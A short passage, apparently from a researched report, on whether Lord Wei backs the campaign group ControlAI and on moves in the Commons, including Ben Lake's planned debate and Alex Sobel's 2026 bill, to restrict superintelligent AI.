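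No evidence has emerged that Wei is a ControlAI supporter. Hunt, Fairfax, Ritchie and the non-affiliated peer Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee all acknowledged ControlAI's help in their January speeches, but Wei has made no known reference to it in Parliament. He could still have signed a statement without mentioning it in the chamber, and only ControlAI's full, current list of names could rule that out.

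Some of the pressure has since moved to the Commons, where Wei has no seat. Mansfield (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, would use a debate on 26 October to seek limits on superintelligent AI and an international agreement to control it. The Labour MP Alex Sobel also brought an AI bill in 2026. Wei could speak or vote on that bill in the Lords only if the Commons passed it first.
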